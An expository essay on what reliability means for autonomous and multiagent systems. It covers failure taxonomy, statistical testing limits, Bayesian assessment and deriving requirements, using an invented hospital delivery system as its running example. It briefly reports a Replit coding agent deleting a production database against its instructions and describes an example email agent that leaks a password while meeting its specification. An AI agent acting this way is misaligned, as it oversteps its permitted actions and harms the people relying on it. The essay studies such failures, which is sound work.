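# Reliability of autonomous and multiagent systems: what the word means and how software engineering, verification and AI try to achieve it

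## The research question and the vocabulary it needs

Reliability is the ability of a system to keep delivering correct service. Engineers usually express it as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. They developed the idea for components with a fixed design and a known job. An autonomous system makes operational decisions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, drones, care robots and software assistants are all autonomous to varying degrees, and many share roads, corridors or databases with other autonomous systems. It is not obvious what a claim of reliability means for such a system, or what evidence could support one.

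### The question as researchers put it in 2019

In March 2019, researchers spent a week on this problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. On the seminar's page, *Engineering Reliable Multiagent Systems* (2019), the organisers, Jürgen Dix, Brian Logan and Michael Winikoff, argued that the public and regulators will not widely accept autonomous systems until someone can show that these systems operate reliably. They said this is very hard to show because a system such as a care robot for elderly people might do vastly more things than existing engineering methods can handle, and because people expect it to "do the right thing" even when its objectives conflict. They concluded that gradually improving existing methods would not be enough. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) instead holds that the established methods still apply, provided engineers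 reinterpret notions like stress, repair and exposure.

The organisers also thought that no single community had the necessary expertise. Some software engineers knew how to build robots and agents, verification researchers knew how to prove things about programs, and others worked on machine learning and on ethics. So the organisers invited researchers from across these fields, 26 by their own count (the list of participants has 25 names). According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl 19112 Schedule*, the first afternoon included talks by Winikoff on "Towards deriving phi" (phi is logicians' usual symbol for a property they want to prove), Louise Dennis on what can be proved about ethical reasoning systems, and Stefano Albrecht on self-driving cars.

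After two days of talks the participants split up to work on four questions:

- How can engineers identify the properties that a particular system needs to satisfy?
- How can they build reliable autonomous systems that learn?
- How can they build reliable ones that interact with people?
- How can they build reliable ones that consist of several agents?

On properties, the participants proposed starting from the way society licenses humans for the same work, and they sketched a three-layer picture of autonomous software to go with it. On learning, they found that much depends on whether there is a trusted model of the world. Planners of telecommunication networks trust their simulators and could use the simulation rules for formal verification, but there is no established model of that sort for driving. The people working on human interaction first had to ask what reliable communication is.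 They took their answer from ordinary conversation, where it involves being truthful, keeping one's knowledge up to date and honouring commitments. On multiple agents, the participants left open the most basic question, which is what it means for a whole system to be "collectively reliable".

Expertise has remained scattered. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2024 workshop that again tried to bring together researchers in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) and researchers in agents and robotics. The formal-methods researchers often lacked industry-scale cases to work on, and the agent researchers tended not to know what formal methods could now do for them. The two communities had some contact, since Alechina, Dennis, Fisher and Logan attended both meetings, but they kept meeting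 and publishing in different places.

Later in 2019, the Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems issued a call for papers on the subject, titled *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent Systems*. Introducing the finished special issue, Dix, Logan and Winikoff split reliability into two challenges: defining a "good decision", and checking that the software will make one in all situations. Formal verification addresses the second challenge, but they warned that the definition may have to include social structures, ethical principles and law. They accepted only two papers, but the pandemic had delayed reviewing, so the number is a poor measure of how active the field was.

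One of the two papers dealt with agents that must respond within strict time limits. In the other, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues tied the reliability of software to how consistently it meets its requirements, which for them comes down to making "good decisions in all situations". They left the question of what a good decision is to psychologists and philosophers, and addressed the technology. That was reasonable for one paper, but the question they left out is the harder half of the problem, and it remained roughly as unresolved as it had been after the seminar.

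### Agents, and systems made of them

An *agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, though researchers have not fully agreed on a definition. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) reports the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is for other AI researchers. The definition the paper presents as least contentious requires autonomy, some ability to interact with other agents, timely reaction to changes in the surroundings, and initiative. Jennings and Wooldridge later shortened this to a computer system in some environment that can act there on its own to meet its design objectives.

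A robot vacuum cleaner that steers round the furniture to clean a floor is an agent. Fisher and colleagues observe that you could also describe a thermostat as an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a fixed temperature, but that its behaviour is too simple for this description to add anything.

An *autonomous system* makes operational decisions without a person approving each one. A robot under remote control is not autonomous, but it becomes at least partly autonomous if it has a control unit that decides its moves. There are many intermediate cases, such as a robot that plans its own path to a goal an operator has set. An agent need not be autonomous in this sense, because a software assistant that waits for approval before every step still chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

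DAISY, a prototype hospital triage system from Farrell and colleagues' case studies, is a real case near the boundary. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms and suggests diagnoses and tests, but a clinician makes the final judgement. DAISY therefore needs to get only its advice right, because whether the patient gets the right treatment also depends on the clinician.

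A *multiagent system* consists of several agents whose results depend on one another's actions. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with an imagined example in which air-traffic control in one country collapses and the computerised systems of its neighbours negotiate over who will track which flight. Agents in such a system need not exchange messages. Two robots trying to go through the same doorway are interacting even if they cannot communicate.

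How an agent makes decisions strongly affects what anyone can check about it. A *BDI agent* is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which are data structures in the running program. The idea began with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning agents, and Rao and Georgeff later gave it a formal logic. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines beliefs as the agent's (possibly incomplete or wrong) information about itself and the world, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing.

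The agent works from a library of plans. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes an entry in the library as

φ[α]ψ

which means that plan α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes condition φ. Walking from *y* to *x*, for example, is a reasonable plan for getting to *x* if the distance is short. Given a goal, the agent looks for an entry whose condition fits its current beliefs, commits to that plan by adding it to its intentions, and executes it, and its beliefs and goals may change as it goes along. In most such systems programmers write the plans in advance, as *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes. An inspector can therefore read the library and see every recipe the agent has, though not which combinations it will end up executing.

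In a *language-model agent*, a large language model makes the decisions and can call software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Such agents generally have no library of plans that people can read, because the model composes its steps as it goes and may compose different ones the next time. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic and learned decision-making as a compromise, because symbolic approaches such as BDI are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

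### An invented hospital

An invented hospital can illustrate all of this together. Its pharmacy sends medicines to the wards by robot. A dispatcher agent receives the orders and assigns each order to one of several delivery robots. Each robot is also an agent and finds its own way along the corridors, around beds and visitors. The robots share the lifts with staff and patients. A pharmacist loads each box, and a nurse takes it out at the ward.

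The system is autonomous because nobody approves the individual assignments or routes. It is also a multiagent system, since a robot that holds a lift delays all the others. The dispatcher could be a BDI agent with a library of assignment plans, or a language model with access to the order database and the robots' positions, and would do the same job. The service also depends on the lifts, though they are not agents in any useful sense.

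Whether the staff are part of "the system" depends on where one draws its boundary. A box wrongly loaded by the pharmacist counts as the system's own mistake if the boundary includes her, and as an outside event that affects the system if it doesn't.

### Fault, error, failure

When something goes wrong in the invented hospital, people will want to know exactly what and where. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for this. A *failure* is the event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error.

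Suppose the heart ward has moved from the third floor to the fifth, and nobody has updated the dispatcher's table of floors. The outdated entry is a fault, and it stays dormant until someone orders something for the heart ward. The dispatcher then looks up the ward, and its internal state now contains a wrong destination, which is an error. The pharmacist may notice the wrong floor number while loading the box and correct it before any user is aware of the problem. If she doesn't, the box arrives on the third floor instead of the fifth, which is a failure.

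The chain also runs from one component to the next. When an error in one component reaches another that relies on it, the failure of the first acts on the second as an external fault. The robot that drove to the third floor had no defect of its own and followed the dispatcher's message exactly, so an engineer who examined only the robot would find nothing to repair.

People can also disagree about which fault to blame. It could be the stale entry, someone's forgetting to update it (omissions by people count as faults), or the designer's decision to let the dispatcher rely on a table that people keep by hand. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which leaves room for this disagreement.

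Under these definitions, people can also disagree about whether a system has failed, because a system fails when it doesn't do what it is for, and the written specification is only somebody's attempt to describe that purpose. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail. The fault is then in the specification, and people may recognise it only once they see the consequences.

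### Reliability and its neighbours

Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability as one attribute of a broader quality, *dependability*, which they define as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Reliability is continuity of correct service. The other attributes are availability (readiness for correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), integrity (absence of improper alterations to the system) and maintainability (the ability to be modified and repaired). Security concerns unauthorised access and use, and combines confidentiality with integrity and availability.

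A system can be highly available but unreliable. If the software of a delivery robot in the invented hospital restarts every ten minutes, for two seconds, and drops its current delivery each time, the robot is still ready for work more than 99.6 per cent of the time. Its availability is high, but it will never complete a trip of more than ten minutes.

A delivery robot that never moves may well be safe, since it will not run anybody over, but it is not reliable, because it delivers nothing. Even its safety depends on what counts as harm. If a patient is waiting for a drug and nobody carries it up by hand, a motionless robot can do harm. A robot that races through the corridors could deliver every box on time, and so be reliable but dangerous. Designers often have to trade these attributes against one another, because a robot that stops whenever its sensor readings are uncertain is safer but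 spends more of the day standing still.

A reliable system can still be insecure. A robot could carry every box to the right nurse on time, yet breach confidentiality by broadcasting the patients' names and prescriptions over an open radio channel.

Authors do not keep to these boundaries. Fisher and colleagues describe a reliable service as one that is "available when needed", which is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues mean by availability. Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean limits on how bad the consequences are when an agent fails. They then leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1 per cent of the time if it behaves well the other 99 per cent. Two reports that an agent is "reliable"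 may therefore be about different properties, so it helps to check which one each author measured.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification for the invented dispatcher requires it to take orders in the sequence they arrive and give each one to the nearest free robot. An engineer correctly proves that the program always does this, so verification is complete. An urgent antibiotic can still wait behind six routine refills, because the specification doesn't mention urgency. Asking a nurse to review the specification would be a form of validation, and it might have revealed the omission.

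The two challenges from the special issue correspond fairly well to this pair. Checking that the software always makes a good decision is verification, and asking whether "good" has the right definition is validation. Software engineers have always had to do both. But with autonomous systems, much of the judgement an operator used to supply, such as knowing without being told that antibiotics come before refills, now has to be in the specification or in whatever the agent has learned.

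Verification can also miss problems when the engineer checks a model or a simulation instead of the machine itself. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements on matters such as the choice of grasping point, collisions and grip force. They checked these with static proofs and with *runtime monitors*, programs that compare a running system's events with its specification. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers deliberately introduced, but the limitations of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

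## Reliability as the probability of failure-free operation

The classical notion of reliability is easiest to see in a single component, such as the invented hospital's lift controller, the small computer that answers the call buttons, moves the cabin and works the doors. Let *T* be the time from switching the controller on to its first failure. Nobody knows *T* in advance, so engineers treat it as a random quantity and define reliability as

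R(t) = P(T > t)

which is the probability that the controller runs for longer than *t* without failing.

How quickly R(t) falls depends on the *failure rate* λ, roughly the chance that a controller which has worked until now will fail in the next hour. In parts that wear, such as door motors, the rate rises with age. If it stays constant, then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the controller has a 93 per cent chance of getting through a 30-day month and a 42 per cent chance of getting through a year. The mean is easy to misread, because a controller with a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 hours.

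Failures per hour is a poor measure of reliability for equipment that is rarely used. The lift's emergency brake may do nothing for years and then have to work once, so the relevant measure is its *probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example. For flight-control computers, they suggest counting failures per flight instead of per hour, because a dangerous failure is most likely at take-off and landing.

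The probability of failure per demand can be converted into a failure rate. If each demand fails with probability *p* and *K* demands arrive per hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that for small *p* this is almost exactly 1 − exp(−Kpt). The failure rate is therefore λ = Kp.

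### Why a fixed program fails at random

A program doesn't wear out or break as hardware does. Given the same input and internal state, an ordinary program does the same thing every time. Butler and Finelli of NASA conceded that in this sense software reliability is meaningless, because a program either meets its specification or doesn't.

The randomness comes from the program's surroundings. Suppose the lift controller has a fault that leaves the doors open whenever people on two floors press their buttons within the same hundredth of a second. The fault is present from the start, but whether it causes a failure on a given day depends on when visitors press the buttons. A failure probability therefore describes a program together with a pattern of use.

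John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, made the pattern of use explicit. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines the *operational profile* as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Musa (1999) sketched one in training slides for a telephone call-forwarding system. Its operations included answered voice calls without a pager, with probability 0.18, unanswered ones, with probability 0.17, and fax calls, with probability 0.15.

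These frequencies affect reliability. If this system mishandled one fax in a hundred and did everything else correctly, it would fail on 0.15 × 0.01 of its calls, or 15 in 10,000. For a customer who receives a tenth as many faxes, the same code would fail on only 1.5 calls in 10,000. The conversion is easy because the fault is known. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that, for a program whose faults nobody has found yet, there was no way to test in one environment and predict the reliability in another.

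Testers can also use the profile to choose test cases in the proportions in which users will produce them. The failure rate in testing is then an estimate of the failure rate in use. Musa and Ackerman let testers save time by leaving out repetitive cases, provided they correct the failure rate afterwards. In their example the correction factor is two, so they expect half as many failures per hour in the field as in the laboratory.

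However, sampling tests by frequency can miss rare but serious demands. If a fire alarm accounts for one in 100,000 demands on the lift controller, 3,000 randomly chosen tests have a 97 per cent chance of including no fire alarms. Musa and Ackerman classify failures by severity, which helps with counting them, but testers still have to include the fire alarm deliberately.

### How many tests a claim needs

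Suppose the controller passes *n* tests, chosen independently from the right profile, without a failure. The hospital wants to claim that its failure probability is below *p*. If the true probability were *p*, the controller would pass all *n* tests with probability (1 − p)^n, and if it were worse than *p*, with a smaller probability still. To have confidence *C* in the claim, the hospital needs this chance of a lucky pass to be at most 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

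n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 1 in 1,000 takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995, demands without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases the number only to 4,603. Making the target failure probability ten times smaller multiplies the number of demands by about ten, because at 95 per cent confidence it is close to 3/*p* for a small failure probability *p*.

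A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 demands. But if the engineers repair the fault behind that failure they have a new program, and strictly the count starts again. (Reliability growth models try to avoid the restart by extrapolating from the history of repairs.)

The 95 per cent means that a controller exactly at the limit would fail this series of tests 95 times out of 100, not that the claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this classical confidence with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the claim is true but requires the assessor to state some belief before testing starts.

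For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives t = −ln(1 − C)/λ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails at most once in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini quote a limit of one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours for systems in civil airliners. They explain that this limit isn't absurd, because across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure occurs, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

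### Can testing ever support such a claim?

Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long testers would expect to wait for a single failure. The wait was over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets for such expensive equipment rarely allow more than ten copies.

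They found one exception: a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The exception doesn't apply to a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Someone, or another program, must also judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion from the Bayesian side. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program (in a particular technical sense) and then sees it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

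R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours of perfect operation therefore give even odds of another thousand.

They also worked out what happens when the observer already has an opinion. In one simple version of their model, an observer who at first gives the program even odds of lasting *b* hours will, after the *t*₀-hour test, give it even odds of lasting *b* + *t*₀ hours. To reach a million hours with a thousand-hour test, the observer must already give the program even odds of lasting 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing.

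Neither pair of authors claimed that extremely reliable software cannot exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The difficulty is knowing that software is this reliable before years of use have demonstrated it.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Assessors always know something about a new system. Its makers may have built similar ones, or it may be very simple. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses such knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states only a partial belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than one in a thousand. The method then considers every complete set of beliefs compatible with that statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

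Say an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the lift controller has no faults at all. The most pessimistic assumption about the other 10 per cent is that the controller would then be only just worse than the claimed limit *p*, where it is most likely to slip through the tests. After *n* successes, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)^n)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this prior belief reduces the number of demands needed to reach 95 per cent confidence from 2,995 to 747. For one failure in a billion hours, it reduces the testing time from 340,000 years to about 85,000. An assessor who was 95 per cent sure at the start would need no tests, but that confidence would then come entirely from the prior belief.

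So nearly all the confidence that a system is ultra-reliable has to come from prior belief, and a prior that strong is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses. If we start from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 per cent after ten successes. "Success" here means producing an ultra-reliable system, which nobody could have checked in the ten earlier cases either.

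Prior confidence is also harder to justify for learned software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accepts that an industrial plant's protection software may be free of faults, but does not accept this for a driverless car's software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. On that view, an assessor of the car's software cannot claim to be "90 per cent sure that there are no faults". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that strong prior confidence could reduce the required test mileage to a feasible level. But it doubts that developers can get this confidence from earlier versions of a learned component, since they cannot explain how the models work.

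Simpler designs are a better answer where they are possible. Engineers can put the critical function in a small separate unit, so that no complicated part needs an extremely low failure probability. Under British nuclear industry guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 tests by the formula above. Formal proof can also add confidence in a small unit, to the extent that the engineers' model of it is accurate.

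Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this but argued that the results are then only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the outputs. They also objected to readers who said they had set a universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what can be shown. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

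A fleet can divide the required driving among many cars. A million cars, each driving one hour a day under the same software, accumulate 3 billion hours in a little over eight years, but the public is on the road with them while the evidence comes in. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts an argument that some of this risk to the public is inevitable, because any claim made before deployment has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. Operators can at least begin with a small fleet and expand it as failure-free hours accumulate. By the formula for R(t) above, an operator with no other evidence who plans to add a tenth to the hours already driven faces a 9 per cent chance of a failure during that stage.

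A car's safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if a fleet's log records only that a failure occurred, but not which kind, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

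None of this justifies claiming, before a complex new system enters service, that it will fail only once in a billion hours. Engineers disagree about what to do instead. Aviation guidance called for good development practice rather than numerical limits on software errors, on the grounds that no method could confirm such limits. By 2011 some people were citing Littlewood and Strigini's argument in defence of that policy. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation is useful if it exposes weak grounds for confidence, and that whether to accept the remaining risk is then a social and political decision. I think they are right about the calculation, but a regulator still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

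### Five premises

All of these calculations rest on assumptions. Musa and Ackerman list some of them openly, and others are built into the mathematics. The classical notion needs five:

1. It is settled what counts as a failure.
2. The demands in testing resemble the demands in use.
3. The system that runs is the system that the engineers tested.
4. The same input gives the same result.
5. The reliabilities of the parts combine by a known rule.

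These assumptions hold fairly well for the lift controller. Everyone agrees that a lift should stop level with the floor and not move with its doors open. A few weeks of logs give a usable profile of button presses. The program changes only when a technician installs a new version, and the same buttons pressed in the same state produce the same movement. The lift needs its controller, motor and doors all to work, so engineers multiply their reliabilities. If these are 0.999, 0.995 and 0.99 over a month, the lift's reliability is about 0.984. This figure is approximate because multiplying assumes that the parts fail independently, and a flooded shaft could stop all three at once, but maintenance staff can still plan with it.

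Failure is harder to define for the dispatcher agent. Suppose it sends an urgent antibiotic first, and a routine refill arrives 40 minutes late. The ward waiting for the refill may call that a failure, while the pharmacist calls it good judgement. The hospital has to decide whether such a delay is a failure before anyone can count the agent's failures.

Testing also may not closely resemble use, because the dispatcher's earlier decisions partly determine the demands it faces later. Where it sent the robots ten minutes ago determines which ones are free now and which orders are still waiting. A new version that assigns orders differently will face different situations, even if the wards order the same medicines. Successive situations also depend on one another, so 3,000 consecutive assignments don't count as 3,000 independent tests.

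The system in use may no longer be the one that was tested, depending on how the hospital built it. A BDI dispatcher's plan library stays the same until a programmer edits it, though its table of wards may change in the meantime. A dispatcher based on a language model can change when the supplier updates the model or someone rewords its instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* asks developers to document every such change and retest whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

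The BDI version can also satisfy the fourth premise if it has a fixed rule for choosing between plans that fit. A language model, however, may assign the same order differently on two occasions. The formula for *n* still works for a randomised program as long as the chance of failure per demand stays stable and the tests are independent. But the engineers can no longer rerun a failed case and conclude from one correct answer that they have repaired the fault.

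The rule for combining parts fails for both versions. If ten robots each had a 99 per cent chance of completing their round, and failed independently, all ten would finish about 90 per cent of the time. But their failures are not independent, because they use the same lifts, get in one another's way, and may all get stuck at the same badly lit corner if they run the same navigation software. All ten could also complete their rounds and still deliver the antibiotic too late, because the dispatcher put it in the wrong round.

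## What counts as a failure when the system makes decisions

Rules that define failure exactly can still conflict. Suppose the invented hospital gives its dispatcher three rules: urgent medicines must arrive within 15 minutes, routine refills must arrive within an hour, and the robots must always leave one lift free for patients. The dispatcher can satisfy all three on a quiet morning, but on a busy one with a lift out of service, that may be impossible. If it is, a tester who checks the results against the rules will record a failure whatever the dispatcher does, and the record won't show whether it made the best choice available.

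Ranking the rules would help, but sometimes the tester also needs to know why the system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a wrong belief about the limit with one that speeds because it believes that doing so briefly is the best way to avoid an accident. Both cars might drive at the same speed, but only the wrong belief about the limit clearly needs repair.

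Rules about results can also be too easy to satisfy. An automated air traffic controller could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Fisher and colleagues therefore ask regulators to specify how active the system must be, for instance by requiring it to grant take-off requests within a reasonable time. They also ask regulators to list explicitly what the system must never do, such as instructing two planes to collide. Human controllers don't need to be told this, and existing requirements assume that a trained operator will behave "professionally" without saying what that involves.

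### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide the decisions of an autonomous system into three layers. The *reactions* layer handles low-level control, as an autopilot does. The *rules* layer contains explicit descriptions of the behaviour required in normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The *principles* layer, which would correspond to airmanship in a human pilot, contains more abstract considerations, often with priorities between them, for situations that the rules don't cover.

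In the hypothetical hospital, a delivery robot's reactions layer stops it when someone steps out of a doorway. Its rules layer requires it to wait for beds and stay out of closed corridors. It needs its principles layer when a closed fire door blocks the only permitted route and a patient upstairs is waiting for adrenaline.

Failure means something different in each layer. An engineer can measure whether the robot stopped in time and compare its route with the rules. To judge a decision the robot made based on principles, the engineer has to know what the robot believed, what alternatives it had, and which one the hospital would have preferred.

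Some systems can do without a serious principles layer. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck or overheats can just switch itself off. Fisher and colleagues don't expect trading software to reason about principles, because trading is too fast, though one might want it to suspend its usual strategy in a market crash. A robot that cares for someone at home needs all three layers. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer, although a few researchers had begun to verify it formally.

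### Deriving requirements from a pilot's licence

Someone still has to work out what the rules and principles should be. Fisher and colleagues turn the 2019 seminar's idea of starting from human licences into a four-step process. Unmanned aircraft are a good example because examiners already test pilots thoroughly.

The process begins with what the licence covers. Examiners check physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land, and engineers can check the software's equivalent skills in simulation. Examiners also set written tests of knowledge, which work for people because human memory is limited, so candidates have to reason about the subject. Software could memorise every answer without being able to apply any of them. Engineers therefore need to test it in situations where it must apply the knowledge, or prove that its decisions are always consistent with that knowledge.

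A pilot should also understand which regulations matter most. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by crossing a geofence (a virtual boundary) into an unpopulated one. The remote operator should warn air traffic control and then cross the boundary. In this case, obeying the geofence would be a failure. Engineers can verify the software's priorities if it represents them explicitly. Otherwise, they have to test the software in scenarios that pose this kind of dilemma.

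Examiners take some of a pilot's abilities for granted. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, may recognise a sound as "bad" without having heard it before, and wants to survive. No regulation tells pilots to keep checking for a missing wing, because they would notice, but an autonomous aircraft has to be designed to detect the loss and avoid manoeuvres that need both wings. Designers can leave out some human weaknesses, such as oversensitivity to criticism.

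The third step is to go through the law and the acceptable reasons for departing from it, and to decide which rules are absolute, which can give way, and how the aircraft would recognise when they should. Fisher and colleagues imagine an aircraft that must crash either into a pile of rubbish or into the car parked next to it. Its designers could program it to minimise the cost of repairs and to rank harm to a person as worse than any damage to property. To follow that ranking, the aircraft must be able to distinguish rubbish, cars and people, so the ethical requirement also creates a requirement for its sensors.

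Finally, engineers look at the controls. A cockpit is designed for someone with hands, human reaction times and common sense. Engineers can have the software operate the existing controls, add an interface for it, or replace the controls altogether. Fisher and colleagues mention a flight in which an exploding engine set off many apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software in the same position would have to work out that the alerts had a single cause.

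This process turns "behave professionally" into a list that engineers can check. They can shorten the list when the system's job is narrow; for example, an autopilot used only at cruising altitude doesn't need to be able to land.

But the list contains only what examiners already test and what analysts remember to ask about. Fisher and colleagues call their process an outline and single out unusual situations as especially hard to anticipate. The process also needs a human job to start from. The invented hospital could draw on how it trains porters and pharmacists, but no human qualification covers sending ten robots down the same corridors at once.

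### Breaking a rule for a good reason

A self-driving car may be right to cross the centre line to avoid an obstacle in its lane if the other lane is clear, so "never cross the line" is a bad definition of correct driving. "Cross only when necessary" is better, but the car must then judge what is necessary.

Fisher and colleagues give examples of principles for making this judgement. If the perceived risk of collision is low, the car should continue at the highest permitted speed. If the risk is high, or the car has little confidence in what it perceives, it should slow down. These principles are sensible, but they depend on accurate perception. Farrell and colleagues describe a vision system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A car that swerved across the line to avoid the picture would be driving badly, even though it was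 following a good principle.

Whether a reason is good enough can also depend on the country. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time barred drivers from speeding even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody should endanger one person to save another. A car that sped to save a passenger's life might do what its designers wanted and still break that law.

Suppose the invented hospital has closed a corridor for floor repairs, and decides that a robot may use it if a patient's life is in danger and there is no other route. The hospital's log later contains an entry for a robot in the closed corridor. There are several possible explanations:

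- The emergency was real and the other route was blocked, so the robot was right.
- The robot had an old map and didn't know about the closure, so it made an error, even if nobody got hurt.
- A faulty alarm reported an emergency that didn't exist. The robot chose sensibly, and the engineers should repair the alarm.

A robot that waited outside the corridor while the patient died would leave no violation in the log at all.

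Allowing exceptions also creates a new way to fail. A robot that treats too many situations as emergencies will keep driving over wet floors, while one that requires overwhelming evidence of an emergency will usually arrive too late. The hospital has to decide how many needless trips over wet floors it would accept to avoid one fatal delay, because testing cannot determine that number.

People also bend rules for less dramatic reasons. Farrell and colleagues use the term *SLEEC requirements* for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. One of their examples, which they say is difficult even to define, is that a robot should be polite and let people pass when this is culturally appropriate. In the invented hospital, a robot might reasonably deliver a refill late because it waited before rolling past a family who had just received bad news.

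SLEEC requirements can also conflict with each other. A personal assistant program should keep its user's health records private, but Fisher and colleagues think it should share them with first-aiders if the user needs emergency help. They also point out that a home robot can build trust by doing what its owner wants, and can lose that trust very quickly by refusing a request because it is slightly illegal.

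Not every system needs all of these properties. Participants in Farrell and colleagues' workshop gave subjective ratings of how much each of their case studies needed properties like these, as well as safety, security, liveness and fairness. Fully autonomous cars rated high on everything. A factory robot and a firefighting drone rated much lower because they do fewer things in more restricted places.

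Fisher and colleagues suggest that regulators could separate behaviour that is clearly ethical, behaviour that is clearly unethical, and behaviour that people have not agreed on. Testers could use the same categories to measure reliability, counting clearly unethical actions as failures and reporting disputed ones separately.

### Rules about sequences of events

Testers often need to know what happened before the final result to tell whether a system broke one of these rules. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) propose representing each run of an agent as a log of events and writing specifications about the log. An agent in an online shop, for example, must authenticate a customer before retrieving that customer's order.

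To write such a specification, designers choose which events to log, which logic to use for stating rules about them, and which basic terms the rules will use. The choice of events matters most here, because two agents with identical logs satisfy the same rules even if they differed in ways the log doesn't record.

Barke and Murali give the example of an email agent whose specification requires it to answer any message from ABC unless it comes from a no-reply address. The agent reads a message from ABC, leaks a password, and then sends its answer. It has still met its specification, because the only events in the specification's vocabulary are reading and sending email.

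One remedy is to forbid everything the designers haven't explicitly allowed. If the agent may only read and answer email, the system can flag a password leak as outside its permissions, unless the agent puts the password in the text of its answer, in which case the log would show only a read and a send. A strict list of permissions also handles justified exceptions badly, since it would keep the hospital robot out of the closed corridor unless somebody had anticipated the emergency.

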